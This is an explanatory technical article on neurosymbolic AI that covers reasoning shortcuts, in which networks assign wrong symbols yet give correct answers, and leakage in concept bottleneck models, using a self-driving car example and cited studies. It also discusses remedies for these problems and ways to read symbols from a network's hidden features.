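The car's two symbols have four combinations. The rule permits "go" only for "neither", so a map that preserves every answer must map "neither" to itself. Each of the three combinations that require a stop can map to any of those three. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. Here are three of the 27.

| True scene | Intended map | Swapped symbols | Every stop becomes a red light |
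|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Red light only |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Red light only |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light only |

If M combinations share an answer, they contribute a factor of Mᴹ to the number of maps, so that number grows very quickly. The car's network also scores green lights, which the rule ignores. Including that symbol gives six combinations for "stop" and two for "go", so there are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 maps.

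The figure of 27 assumes that the training images include all four combinations. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, training would not constrain the network's output for a pedestrian without a red light. There would then be 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 maps, and with nine of them the car would drive on in that situation.

It also assumes that the network can learn any map. Suppose instead that one network receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and outputs red_light, while another receives only the road and outputs pedestrian. When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the car must go, so both networks must output 0. When only the light is red, the road network still receives an empty road and outputs 0, so the traffic-light network must output 1 to stop the car. By the same argument, the road network must output 1 for a pedestrian, which leaves only the intended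 map.

This argument holds only if the training data includes, for each symbol, images in which only that symbol is true. If every pedestrian in the training data stood at a red light, the road network could always output 0 without causing a wrong action.

Under other rules too, shortcuts can remain even when the network processes each input separately. Marconato and colleagues give the example of XOR, which is true if exactly one of two bits is 1. A network that receives both bits together has 15 shortcuts. Processing the bits separately leaves one, in which the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

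### Digits that add up

Another of their examples has just two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, written with pictures of handwritten digits. The network reads one picture at a time and learns only from the totals. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both totals right, because 3 + 6 is also 9 and 1 + 4 is also 5. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

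Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes all 59 wrong readings. The first sum forces the network to read 5 correctly, which also determines 4. The second determines 3 and then 2. New combinations help because they constrain the same digits in different ways. A million more pictures of the original two sums would leave all 60 readings possible.

The result depends on the network reading each digit separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network can read every pair with a total of 10 as 8 and 2 without learning the digits. A network that reads one picture at a time can't do this for two pictures of a 5, because it would have to read one as an 8 and the other as a 2.

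Weaker training signals allow even simpler shortcuts. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three pictures of digits, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every picture as 0 always satisfies it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such trivial solutions from those where the network learns a different interpretation that also fits the rules. The swapped symbols in the car are the second kind, and they are harder to notice because both symbols still depend on something in the scene.

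### When someone reuses the symbols

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut does no harm if only the car's actions matter and the rule never changes. It becomes dangerous when someone relies on the symbols themselves.

They imagine installing the car's network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network outputs a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the ambulance drives on. The 27 maps, which are equally good for the car, behave very differently here:

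| Behavior of the ambulance in an emergency | Maps |
|---|---|
| Drives on in some or all scenes with a pedestrian | 15 |
| Stops for every pedestrian, but also stops needlessly at red lights | 8 |
| Always acts correctly | 4 |

Only one of the last four is the intended map. The other three get red_light wrong in some scenes with a pedestrian, so their explanations can still be false.

Shortcuts also weaken formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car stops whenever the symbol *pedestrian* is true, but this doesn't guarantee that the car stops for people if the network fails to assign them that symbol. If she later trains the car to recognize stop signs, the network may classify them as red lights, since both require a stop.

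### Measuring symbols as well as answers

The accuracy of the actions can reveal little about whether the symbols are assigned correctly. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images: 500 with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 300 with only a red light, 100 with only a pedestrian and 100 with both.

| Map the network has learned | Actions correct | red_light correct | pedestrian correct |
|---|---|---|---|
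| Intended | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped symbols | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Every stop becomes a red light | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The last network seems fairly accurate even in its symbols, but its explanation is false whenever it stops only because of a pedestrian. Engineers should therefore check the symbols separately for each kind of scene.

Researchers often study such errors with rsbench, a collection of test tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. It includes a measure called concept collapse, which shows how far a network merges different combinations of symbols into one. This measure would detect the error in the network that reports a red light for every stop, but not the swapped symbols, because swapping symbols doesn't merge any combinations.

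Experiments confirm that trained networks make errors where the rule still gives the right answer. In the preprint *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on the arithmetic tasks in rsbench using only the answers, with ten runs per task. Of 40,000 test results, 94 had a correct answer but wrong digits, and all 94 involved a product of zero. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so the network can misread the other digit without changing the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, every shortcut occurred with 7 instead.

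Some of these 94 cases may not be systematic, however. Xu estimated that independent misreadings of single digits, at each network's observed error rates, would have produced about 62 such cases, which the rule would also have hidden. The remaining third is better evidence that training on answers alone encourages networks to assign the wrong symbols.

Xu also trained twenty networks on synthetic inputs, using the rule from CLE4EVR, an rsbench task about the colors, shapes, materials and sizes of two objects. The networks produced 20,223 correct answers with wrong symbols. This shows that such errors need not be rare when a rule gives the same answer for many combinations of symbols, although the figure is a total and not a rate.

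Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they list many published cases in which systems trained in the usual way learned them, including on BDD-OIA, the driving task from which the car example is taken.

### What the remedies cost

Engineers can reduce shortcuts by adding labels, tasks or restrictions on the network. For the car, we can count how many shortcuts each remedy removes. The test results in the last column come from a comparison by Marconato and colleagues. Kandinsky and CLEVR are tasks about colored shapes and objects.

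| Remedy | Main cost | Maps left for the car | Did it prevent all shortcuts in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol labels for every combination | Labelling images by hand | 1 | Yes on digit sums, Kandinsky and CLEVR; no on BDD-OIA |
| Ambulance rule as an additional task | Correct actions for emergencies | 4 | Yes on digit sums, for training on several tasks |
| Reconstruction | Another network and more training | 6 | Yes on digit sums |
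| Separate inputs | Finding each object in the image | 1 | No on Kandinsky |
| Ensemble (BEARS) | Training 5 to 10 networks | 27 | Not its purpose; it flags uncertain symbols |

Symbol labels are the most direct remedy, but a few may not be enough. Labelling the images that show only a pedestrian reduces the car's 27 maps to 9. Also labelling those that show only a red light leaves 3, and removing the last two shortcuts requires labels for images that show both. A flexible network can match all the labels it receives and still get the unlabelled combinations wrong. In BDD-OIA, the rule uses 20 true-or-false symbols, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

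With prototypes, an engineer labels only a few examples of each symbol, and the network assigns a new image to the symbol whose examples it most resembles. This can work as well as full labelling if the examples form clearly separate groups in the network's hidden features. Street scenes may not meet that condition, and prototypes also failed to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Large pretrained models can supply labels with less effort, but they sometimes get even basic symbols wrong.

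Training on several tasks helps only if the added tasks rule out wrong readings that the first task allows. For the two sums, also asking whether the first digit is greater than the second reduces the 60 possible readings to 15. Asking for the product of the digits instead leaves 4, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Using all three tasks leaves only the correct reading.

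In reconstruction, another network has to recreate the input from the symbols. This penalizes a network that merges different inputs, because one symbol can't be turned back into two digits. It reduces the number of digit readings from 60 to 36, but reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 remains possible because each digit still gets a different symbol. The swapped symbols in the car remain possible for the same reason. Recreating a pedestrian from a street scene is also much harder than recreating a digit, because the system first has to separate the person from the background.

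Processing each object as a separate input requires no symbol labels and, in theory, works very well in the car example. In practice, someone has to outline each object or use a detector to find it, and the detector makes mistakes. Separate inputs also can't stop a network from confusing properties of the same object, such as its shape and color, if it processes the whole object at once.

Another possibility is to add a rule, such as Marconato and colleagues' suggestion that a light can't be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a network that correctly outputs green_light then can't output red_light in place of pedestrian. But a network that receives the whole image could still switch green_light off whenever a pedestrian appears, so this rule isn't enough on its own. For sums of digits, there is no sensible rule to add because the rules of addition are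 already complete.

Renaming the symbols after training repairs only one of the car's 26 shortcuts, the one in which the network swaps the symbols for red lights and pedestrians. An engineer could run the network on labelled images, notice that red_light responds to pedestrians, and exchange the two names. In 21 of the other shortcuts, the network assigns the same symbols to scenes it should distinguish, so renaming cannot recover the lost information.

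### Ensembles that flag uncertain symbols

If labels are too expensive and shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which symbols are unreliable. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this. Marconato and colleagues report that networks tend to be very confident even about symbols they have learned wrongly.

BEARS, which Marconato and others introduced in 2024, trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for learning different maps from inputs to symbols. For a pedestrian, one network might output "red light only" and another "pedestrian only". Both outputs lead to a stop, so the averaged prediction is still a stop with full certainty, but the average score of each symbol is 0.5. When the road is clear, the networks agree, because the correct action is to go and that requires both symbols to be absent.

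*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal result as equal probability for all combinations that fit the data equally well. For any scene in which the car must stop, "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both" would each get a probability of 1/3, so each symbol would have a score of 2/3. The honest explanation would be "there is a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the system can't tell which", which adds nothing to the rule. Training on actions alone doesn't justify a more specific explanation.

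The reasoner needs all three of these probabilities. If it received only the two scores of 2/3 and multiplied them as if the symbols were independent, it would give "neither" a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The probability of stopping would fall from 1 to 8/9, even though the symbols from every network in the ensemble lead to stopping. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that, for most rules, a single network that treats its symbols as independent can't represent this kind of uncertainty.

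In the reported experiments, BEARS identified unreliable symbols better than other common ways of estimating uncertainty. A later method, NeSyDM, matched or improved on BEARS with a single network that fills in the symbols step by step. Neither method removes the shortcuts, and the networks in an ensemble may agree on a wrong symbol because they have all learned the same shortcut. But an engineer can use the uncertain symbols to see where labels would be most useful, and choosing images this way reduced the number of labels needed.

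*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example of how well-chosen labels rule out wrong assignments. Four network outputs must use the labels 0 to 3 once each, and the outputs form two pairs that must each add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Given the correct label of one output, two assignments remain. Adding the correct label of an output in the other pair leaves only one.

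### Proving that a task has no shortcuts

Ideally, developers would know before training whether a task allows shortcuts. In the car example, they can count the shortcuts by hand. For larger tasks, the countrss program in rsbench estimates the number, but the program assumes that the network processes the inputs separately.

Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. If a shortcut exists, a single wrong assignment that satisfies the rules is enough to prove it, and a computer can check that assignment quickly. Nobody knows a similarly short proof, for every shortcut-free task, that no such assignment exists. A method that always decided the question quickly would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

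They also showed that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Finding the smallest set of corrections from a given list is NP-hard. All three results concern the worst case, so particular tasks may still be easy.

Simple tests, such as checking only whether any two labels can be exchanged, can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three outputs, in which each output must be one more than the one before, and 0 follows 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this rule, but exchanging any two labels breaks it. The test therefore misses the two assignments that are shortcuts.

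They therefore wrote a program that searches directly for up to 10,000 alternative assignments, and tried it on eight rsbench tasks. When it found shortcuts, another program fixed outputs to their correct labels one at a time until no shortcuts remained. The first program counts the ways to label the network's outputs, so its figures aren't comparable with the car's 27 maps.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each label is used exactly once | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
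|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | Failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Failed |

Each search took less than a second, so shortcuts were easy to find in these tasks despite the worst-case result. The high counts for the last four tasks may be too high, because Takemura and colleagues represented each task by only two to eight synthetic examples, and the complete training data might rule out many of these assignments. The two failures are puzzling, because fixing every output to its correct label would by definition leave only the intended assignment.

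Xu criticizes a different part of their work, a method for grouping shortcuts that differ only by a relabelling. The method assumes that all outputs share one list of labels, but in CLE4EVR some outputs are colors and others are shapes. Using one list for both made 90.91% of the pairs of assignments seem unrelated. When Xu gave each output its own list, the figure was 0%. The proofs about deciding and counting don't use this grouping.

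For the synthetic BDD-OIA examples, the repair worked only after the program had fixed all 21 outputs. That amounts to supplying every symbol's meaning by hand, so the rule determines none of them.

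## Leakage: symbol scores that carry extra information

If engineers label every symbol in the training images, the network can learn to detect red lights, and reasoning shortcuts become much less likely. But a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the light is red. The part of the system that makes the decision may use this extra information, a problem researchers call leakage. An explanation that cites only the red light then leaves out part of the reason for the decision.

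### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) developed from older work. These models have a concept extractor g, but a second model f replaces the reasoner and predicts the answer from the symbol scores alone. For an image x, the prediction is f(g(x)). The model f learns from examples how the symbols relate to the answer, so nobody writes rules for it.

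Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

1. In independent training, g learns to predict the symbols from the images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true symbols, as people labelled them. Only in the finished system does f receive scores from g.
2. In sequential training, g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns from the scores that g produces.
3. In joint training, both learn at once. The training algorithm minimizes the loss for the answer plus λ times the loss for the symbols, where λ is a number the engineer chooses.

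Only joint training lets the correct answers influence the symbol scores. In independent training with yes/no labels, f never receives a score such as 0.6, so it can't learn to treat 0.6 and 0.7 differently.

One task was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing color. The error rate was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong. Joint training therefore seemed to give better answers without making the symbols less accurate, but leakage could produce the same result.

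### The same symbols with different scores

Suppose some of the car's training images show a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The car should go, but the system has no symbol for an officer. For simplicity, none of the 1,000 images shows a pedestrian.

| Scene | Images | Is there a red light? | red_light score | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No red light | 500 | No | 0.1 | Go |
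| Red light | 400 | Yes | 0.7 | Stop |
| Red light, officer waves traffic through | 100 | Yes | 0.6 | Go |

If f learns to stop the car whenever the score is above 0.65, it chooses the right action for every image. The symbol is also correct for every image if scores above 0.5 count as true. But f distinguishes the last two scenes by a 0.1 difference in score that no symbol represents.

Printing the score does not solve the problem. "The car stopped because red_light was 0.7, which is above 0.65" accurately describes what f did, but a reader would take a score of 0.6 to mean a less certain red light and would not guess that it meant a police officer.

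Joint training can create this difference because doing so lowers the total loss. Moving the score from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the usual symbol loss for an image from 0.36 to 0.51, but it lets f get the action right. In sequential training the difference can arise by accident, for instance if the officer's arm partly covers the light and lowers g's confidence about it.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the extra information, because 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1. But f must then choose the same action for both scenes. Its most accurate choice is to stop, which is wrong for the 100 images with an officer, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, as deciding from the most probable case does.

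Joint training could still lower the score for the officer scenes to 0.4, which rounds to "no red light". The symbol would then be wrong in 100 images, and an engineer could find these errors by comparing the symbol with the labels.

### The first experiments

Two papers from 2021 showed that leakage happens in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays for which doctors had recorded ten clinical features. They trained models with only one of these features as a symbol, and compared them with a predictor given the feature's true value. That predictor had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the feature. The jointly trained models had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten features, so their single score must have carried information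 beyond its own feature.

Sequential and independent training gave errors close to those of the predictor given true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that works as intended. Even the independent models did slightly better than that predictor on six of the ten features, probably because f still receives graded scores when the system runs.

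Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak a lot of information. Their system classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the symbols "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both symbols were always false and f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the network's boundary between fours and other digits, so it carries some information about the shape of every digit.

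The next experiment used symbols with no meaning. Each symbol split the images into two groups with a random flat boundary in the space of pixel values. The task was to classify images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as even or odd.

| Number of random symbols | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

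A similar network with access to all the pixels reached 99%, so the graded scores of 100 meaningless symbols carried most of the information needed for the task. The yes/no values also did far better than guessing, because combinations of them can encode extra information. Two symbols have only four combinations, but 112 have about 5 × 10³³, enough to give every photograph in the world its own. Rounding the scores to yes/no therefore limits leakage much more in the car example than in the bird example.

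### What a fixed rule lets through

A learned second model can use the scores in any way that fits the training data. It might even learn to stop at 0.6 and go at 0.7. Marra and colleagues point out that the meaning of two probabilities determines how they may be combined, but a generic network isn't constrained to combine them that way.

The car's rule does respect it. For a red_light score r and a pedestrian score p, a reasoner that adds up the cases computes the probability of stopping as 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). With p at 0, red_light scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give stopping probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and the car stops in both scenes. Raising either score never makes a stop less likely. The reasoner can't use the 0.1 difference as a signal for the officer, so it gets those 100 images wrong, just as a learned model with rounded scores would.

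However, a fixed rule doesn't block all leakage if the scores are graded. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and the system has no symbol for it. The action label, "stop", pushes up the scores for red light and pedestrian, while the labels for those symbols, both "no", push them down. If the symbol loss counts half as much as the action loss, the total loss is lowest when the probability of stopping is two-thirds. The network can reach this by giving each symbol a score of 0.42. Both scores are then correctly below 0.5, but the car still stops. The reasoner's derivation attributes the stop to a possible red light or pedestrian and doesn't include the tree.

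The same arithmetic sensibly stops the car when the scores for several blurred figures in fog add up. The reasoner cannot distinguish real uncertainty about pedestrians from a pair of scores that stand for a tree. A system that first decides whether each symbol is true, as Logic Tensor Networks do at decision time, would judge both symbols false and drive into the tree, though its explanation would be complete.

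When the scores are rounded and the rule is fixed, extra information can change the action only by making a symbol false when it should be true, or the reverse. Engineers can look for these errors with labelled images, and the errors are not rare. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested labelled symbols on combinations absent from training and found that misread symbols still satisfied the knowledge base. Certificates based on them were wrong 13.8% of the time, even when the design tied the symbols to regions of the image.

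### Measuring leakage

The accuracy of the symbols can't reveal leakage, as the officer example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore measure how much a symbol's score reveals about the answer beyond what the symbol's true value reveals. For a true value c, a score ĉ and an answer y, their concepts-task leakage is

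CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the entropy of the answer, its uncertainty before one knows anything about the image. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the officer example, the action has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing whether there is a red light removes 63% of that uncertainty, and knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.37. For a system with several symbols, CTL is the average over all of them. A related measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much information the symbols carry about each other.

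Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that had the same results on ordinary tests but leaked different amounts. On one dataset of simple shapes, two models had 100% accuracy on the symbols and on the answers. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true symbols, one model did as well as the symbols allowed, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. CTL and ICL were correctly higher for the second model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also well above zero even for models with rounded symbols, which had almost no leakage by the new measures.

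*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It compares the F1 scores of two simple classifiers, one trained on the true symbols and the other on the predicted scores. F1 combines the share of predicted stops that are right with the share of actual stops that the classifier finds. In the officer example, F1 for "stop" is 0.89 from the true symbol and 1 from the score, a gap of 0.11. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues also use information theory in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

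A low CTL can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic variant and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from one training run. ECBM's CTL is so low because the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its symbols. Its symbol scores carry hardly any extra information, but an explanation that cites them has the same weakness as one from a reasoner placed beside the network.

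### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to add the missing symbol. With a symbol for the officer, the rule becomes

stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ (red_light ∧ ¬officer),

and the system no longer needs the difference between 0.6 and 0.7. The cost is that someone has to notice what is missing and label it in the training images. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete sets of symbols in 14 of 15 comparisons. They recommend training several second models on the true symbols before building anything else. If even a flexible one performs poorly, as it would in the officer example, where 90% is the limit, the set is incomplete.

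On a task with three symbols, Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled output to learn the missing symbol. The extra output didn't reliably match that symbol, and the labelled scores still leaked.

Leakage also increases when the second model is too simple for the task. A weighted sum with a threshold can't compute XOR, for example, so joint training may put the result of the XOR into the scores. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in 7 of 9 comparisons. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) makes a similar criticism of linear second models and replaces them with one based on decision trees. More flexible second models are usually harder for people to read.

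A larger λ gives the symbol labels more weight. Parisini and colleagues tested this on a task with the same form as the car's rule: the answer is "yes" if either of two symbols is true. With λ at 0.01, the first symbol's score matched the answer more closely than it matched the symbol, as if red_light had come to mean "stop". Higher values reduced the leakage but never eliminated it, and above about 10 the models often learned the task badly.

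Other methods penalize extra information directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says a score should keep all the information about its symbol and nothing else, and treats rounding as an improvised way to achieve this. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds such a penalty to training and reports less leakage in every type of model it tested, on three image datasets. But it measures leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score and the related Niche Impurity Score. Parisini and colleagues found that the Oracle score was unreliable and that the Niche score was apparently lower in models that leaked more, so the result needs checking with a better measure.

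Independent training with rounded symbols remains the surest way to keep CTL and ICL near zero. How much accuracy it loses depends on how complete the symbols are. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the symbols from five datasets, the best accuracy a second model could reach from the true values of the remaining symbols fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Rounding can also make explanations longer. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for selecting symbols, needed more symbols with yes/no values than with graded scores on every dataset.

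### Should engineers allow some leakage?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that these drawbacks are too serious, because real sets of symbols are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify birds from only 22 attributes. An independently trained model was right 47.61% of the time. A hybrid model, which also passed 500 unnamed outputs to f, was right 73.31% of the time and recognized the 22 attributes almost equally well.

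Such models often ignore their symbols, so he added a loss term that measures how well f predicts the answer when every symbol has its true value. In one type of model, this made training only about 10% longer. To check the result, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species across models. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, about as many as two independent models trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the extra term, the hybrid and the independent model shared 2.01.

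This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named attributes in much the same way, but weaker evidence that those attributes determine its answers, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The gap in accuracy means the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs, and the unnamed outputs are the obvious reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of symbols. The first point is fair, but in the second Espinosa Zarlenga confuses a complete set of symbols with a complete list of f's inputs. A model's 22 symbols may leave out too much about birds, but if the model rounds them, a list of those symbols includes everything that f used. For the hybrid model, the same list omits 500 of f's inputs.

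If engineers accept leakage, unnamed outputs are easier to account for than extra information inside a named score. When f is a weighted sum, engineers can calculate how much the unnamed outputs contributed and show that figure next to the symbols. They can't divide the red_light score of 0.6 this way, because one number represents both the light and the officer. "There is a red light" is true both when the car stops and when the officer waves it through, so it can't explain why the car behaved differently.

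## Passing hidden features between network and reasoner

A network's hidden features hold much more information than the few scores it outputs, so engineers sometimes connect the reasoner to those features directly. They can read symbols from the features to explain a decision, replace the network's later layers with rules, or let features pass in both directions. But hidden features have no names, so somebody has to find out what they respond to. Some information from the image may also reach the decision without passing through the stated rule, which then explains only part of the decision.

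### Reading symbols from a trained network

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, trained three networks on drawings of trains. Each learned to recognize one type of train from 25,000 images labeled only by type, and was about 99% accurate. The researchers also wrote an ontology that relates the types to simpler symbols. For example, a train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train, and a train is long if it has at least three wagons or at least two long ones.

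To explain a network's output in these terms, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on images with a label for one symbol, such as "long train", and recorded the activations of its later layers.
2. They trained a small classifier, which they call a mapping network, to predict the symbol from those activations. The original network stayed the same.
3. For a new image, they ran the original network and then the mapping networks, and gave the resulting symbols to a reasoner as facts.
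4. The reasoner looked for a minimal set of facts and rules from which the network's output follows.

In one case, the network classified a train as type B, and the mapping networks identified it as a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. The reasoner's justification was that a long freight train is any train that is both long and a freight train, and that all long freight trains are type B.

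The mapping networks needed only 800 training images. When labels were scarce, they were usually more accurate than networks that learned the same symbols directly from the images, which suggests that the original network had already extracted much of the information needed to identify the symbols. Most of them also worked with a small part of the activations. The mapping network for "war train" was 97.2% accurate with all 10,480 activations and 99.3% accurate with the best four.

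De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then checked the justifications for 1,000 images per network. An image can have several justifications because more than one minimal set may be enough.

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

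A justification counts as correct here if the mapping networks identified every symbol in it correctly. This does not test whether the original network used those symbols, and the rules come from the ontology, which was not used to train the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this and describe the justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its output. They compare the choice of ontology to describing the same geometry in Cartesian or polar coordinates. But Cartesian and polar coordinates can be converted exactly into each other, whereas a rule in the ontology may not correspond to any step in the network.

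### Why a readable feature may have no effect

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected to find mainly symbols relevant to a network's task. A symbol is relevant if, in some situation, learning that it is true lets one infer the type of train. Relevant symbols were generally the easiest to read. No mapping network could reliably detect wagons with open roofs, which are irrelevant to all three types of train.

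But "long train" was readable from the type C network, although it is not relevant to type C. The researchers attribute this to the data, since most type C trains in the images are long. For example, one kind has an empty wagon, a passenger wagon and a freight wagon, and any train with three wagons is long. The network might therefore use the number of wagons as a clue. Or it might detect the three kinds of wagon and never use the length, and a mapping network could still work out the length from the same activations. The mapping network could be equally accurate in both cases.

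For example, the brake-light network may have a hidden feature that detects red lights but has zero weight towards "stop". A mapping network could read red_light from it perfectly, even though the feature has no effect on the car. Unused features can easily arise, for instance when engineers start from a network that has already learned another task.

Suppose the network has no red-light feature. A mapping network could learn to predict red_light from the brake-light feature, and it would be right on 95% of the 1,000 test images described earlier. In this case the brake-light feature does affect the decision, but it doesn't represent a red light.

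In their survey of such methods, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out that researchers train these classifiers separately from the network. A classifier may therefore detect only a correlation between the activations and the symbol.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered parts of each image with a grey square to check what their mapping networks responded to. For one train, the output for "has a passenger wagon" fell when the square covered the passenger wagon. They looked at 1,200 such tests, across 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and could make sense of the result in 94% of the images. This is good evidence about what the symbols mean, but it doesn't show that the original network used them.

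That requires changing the feature itself and running the rest of the network. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a neuron in a language model the value it would have had if the subject of the sentence had been plural, and measured how much this changed the model's choice of verb form. The four activations that reveal a war train would be convenient to test in a similar way. If giving them the values they have for other trains changed the network's answer, the justification would have much better support.

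More recent research often uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that each respond to fewer things than a typical neuron. This can reveal features that nobody thought to label. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of research on networks' internal computations, describes how amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a language model write as if it were the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary answer, where it is much less active. Stan and colleagues still list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

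### Replacing the later layers with rules

If an engineer removes the network's later layers and has rules make the decision from the remaining features, the rules certainly affect the output. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) does this with convolutional networks, which process images with small pattern detectors called filters. A filter moves across its input and produces a grid of numbers that measure how strongly its pattern appears in each place.

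1. NeSyFOLD runs a trained network on all the training images. It reduces each grid from the last convolutional layer to one number by squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root.
2. It sets a threshold for each filter, θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation, calculated from that filter's numbers across all the training images. The filter counts as active in an image if its number is above the threshold.
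3. A rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M, learns from these yes/no values which active and inactive filters indicate which class.
4. For a new image, the system runs the convolutional layers, applies the thresholds and follows the rules. It no longer uses the layers that came after them.

If a filter's numbers have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5. A value of 9.4 then counts as inactive, while 9.6 and 40 both count as active. A learned rule might look like this, once the filters have names:

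bathroom ← bathtub ∧ ¬bed ∧ ¬exception

Other rules define the exception, in the way that "birds fly" has an exception for penguins.

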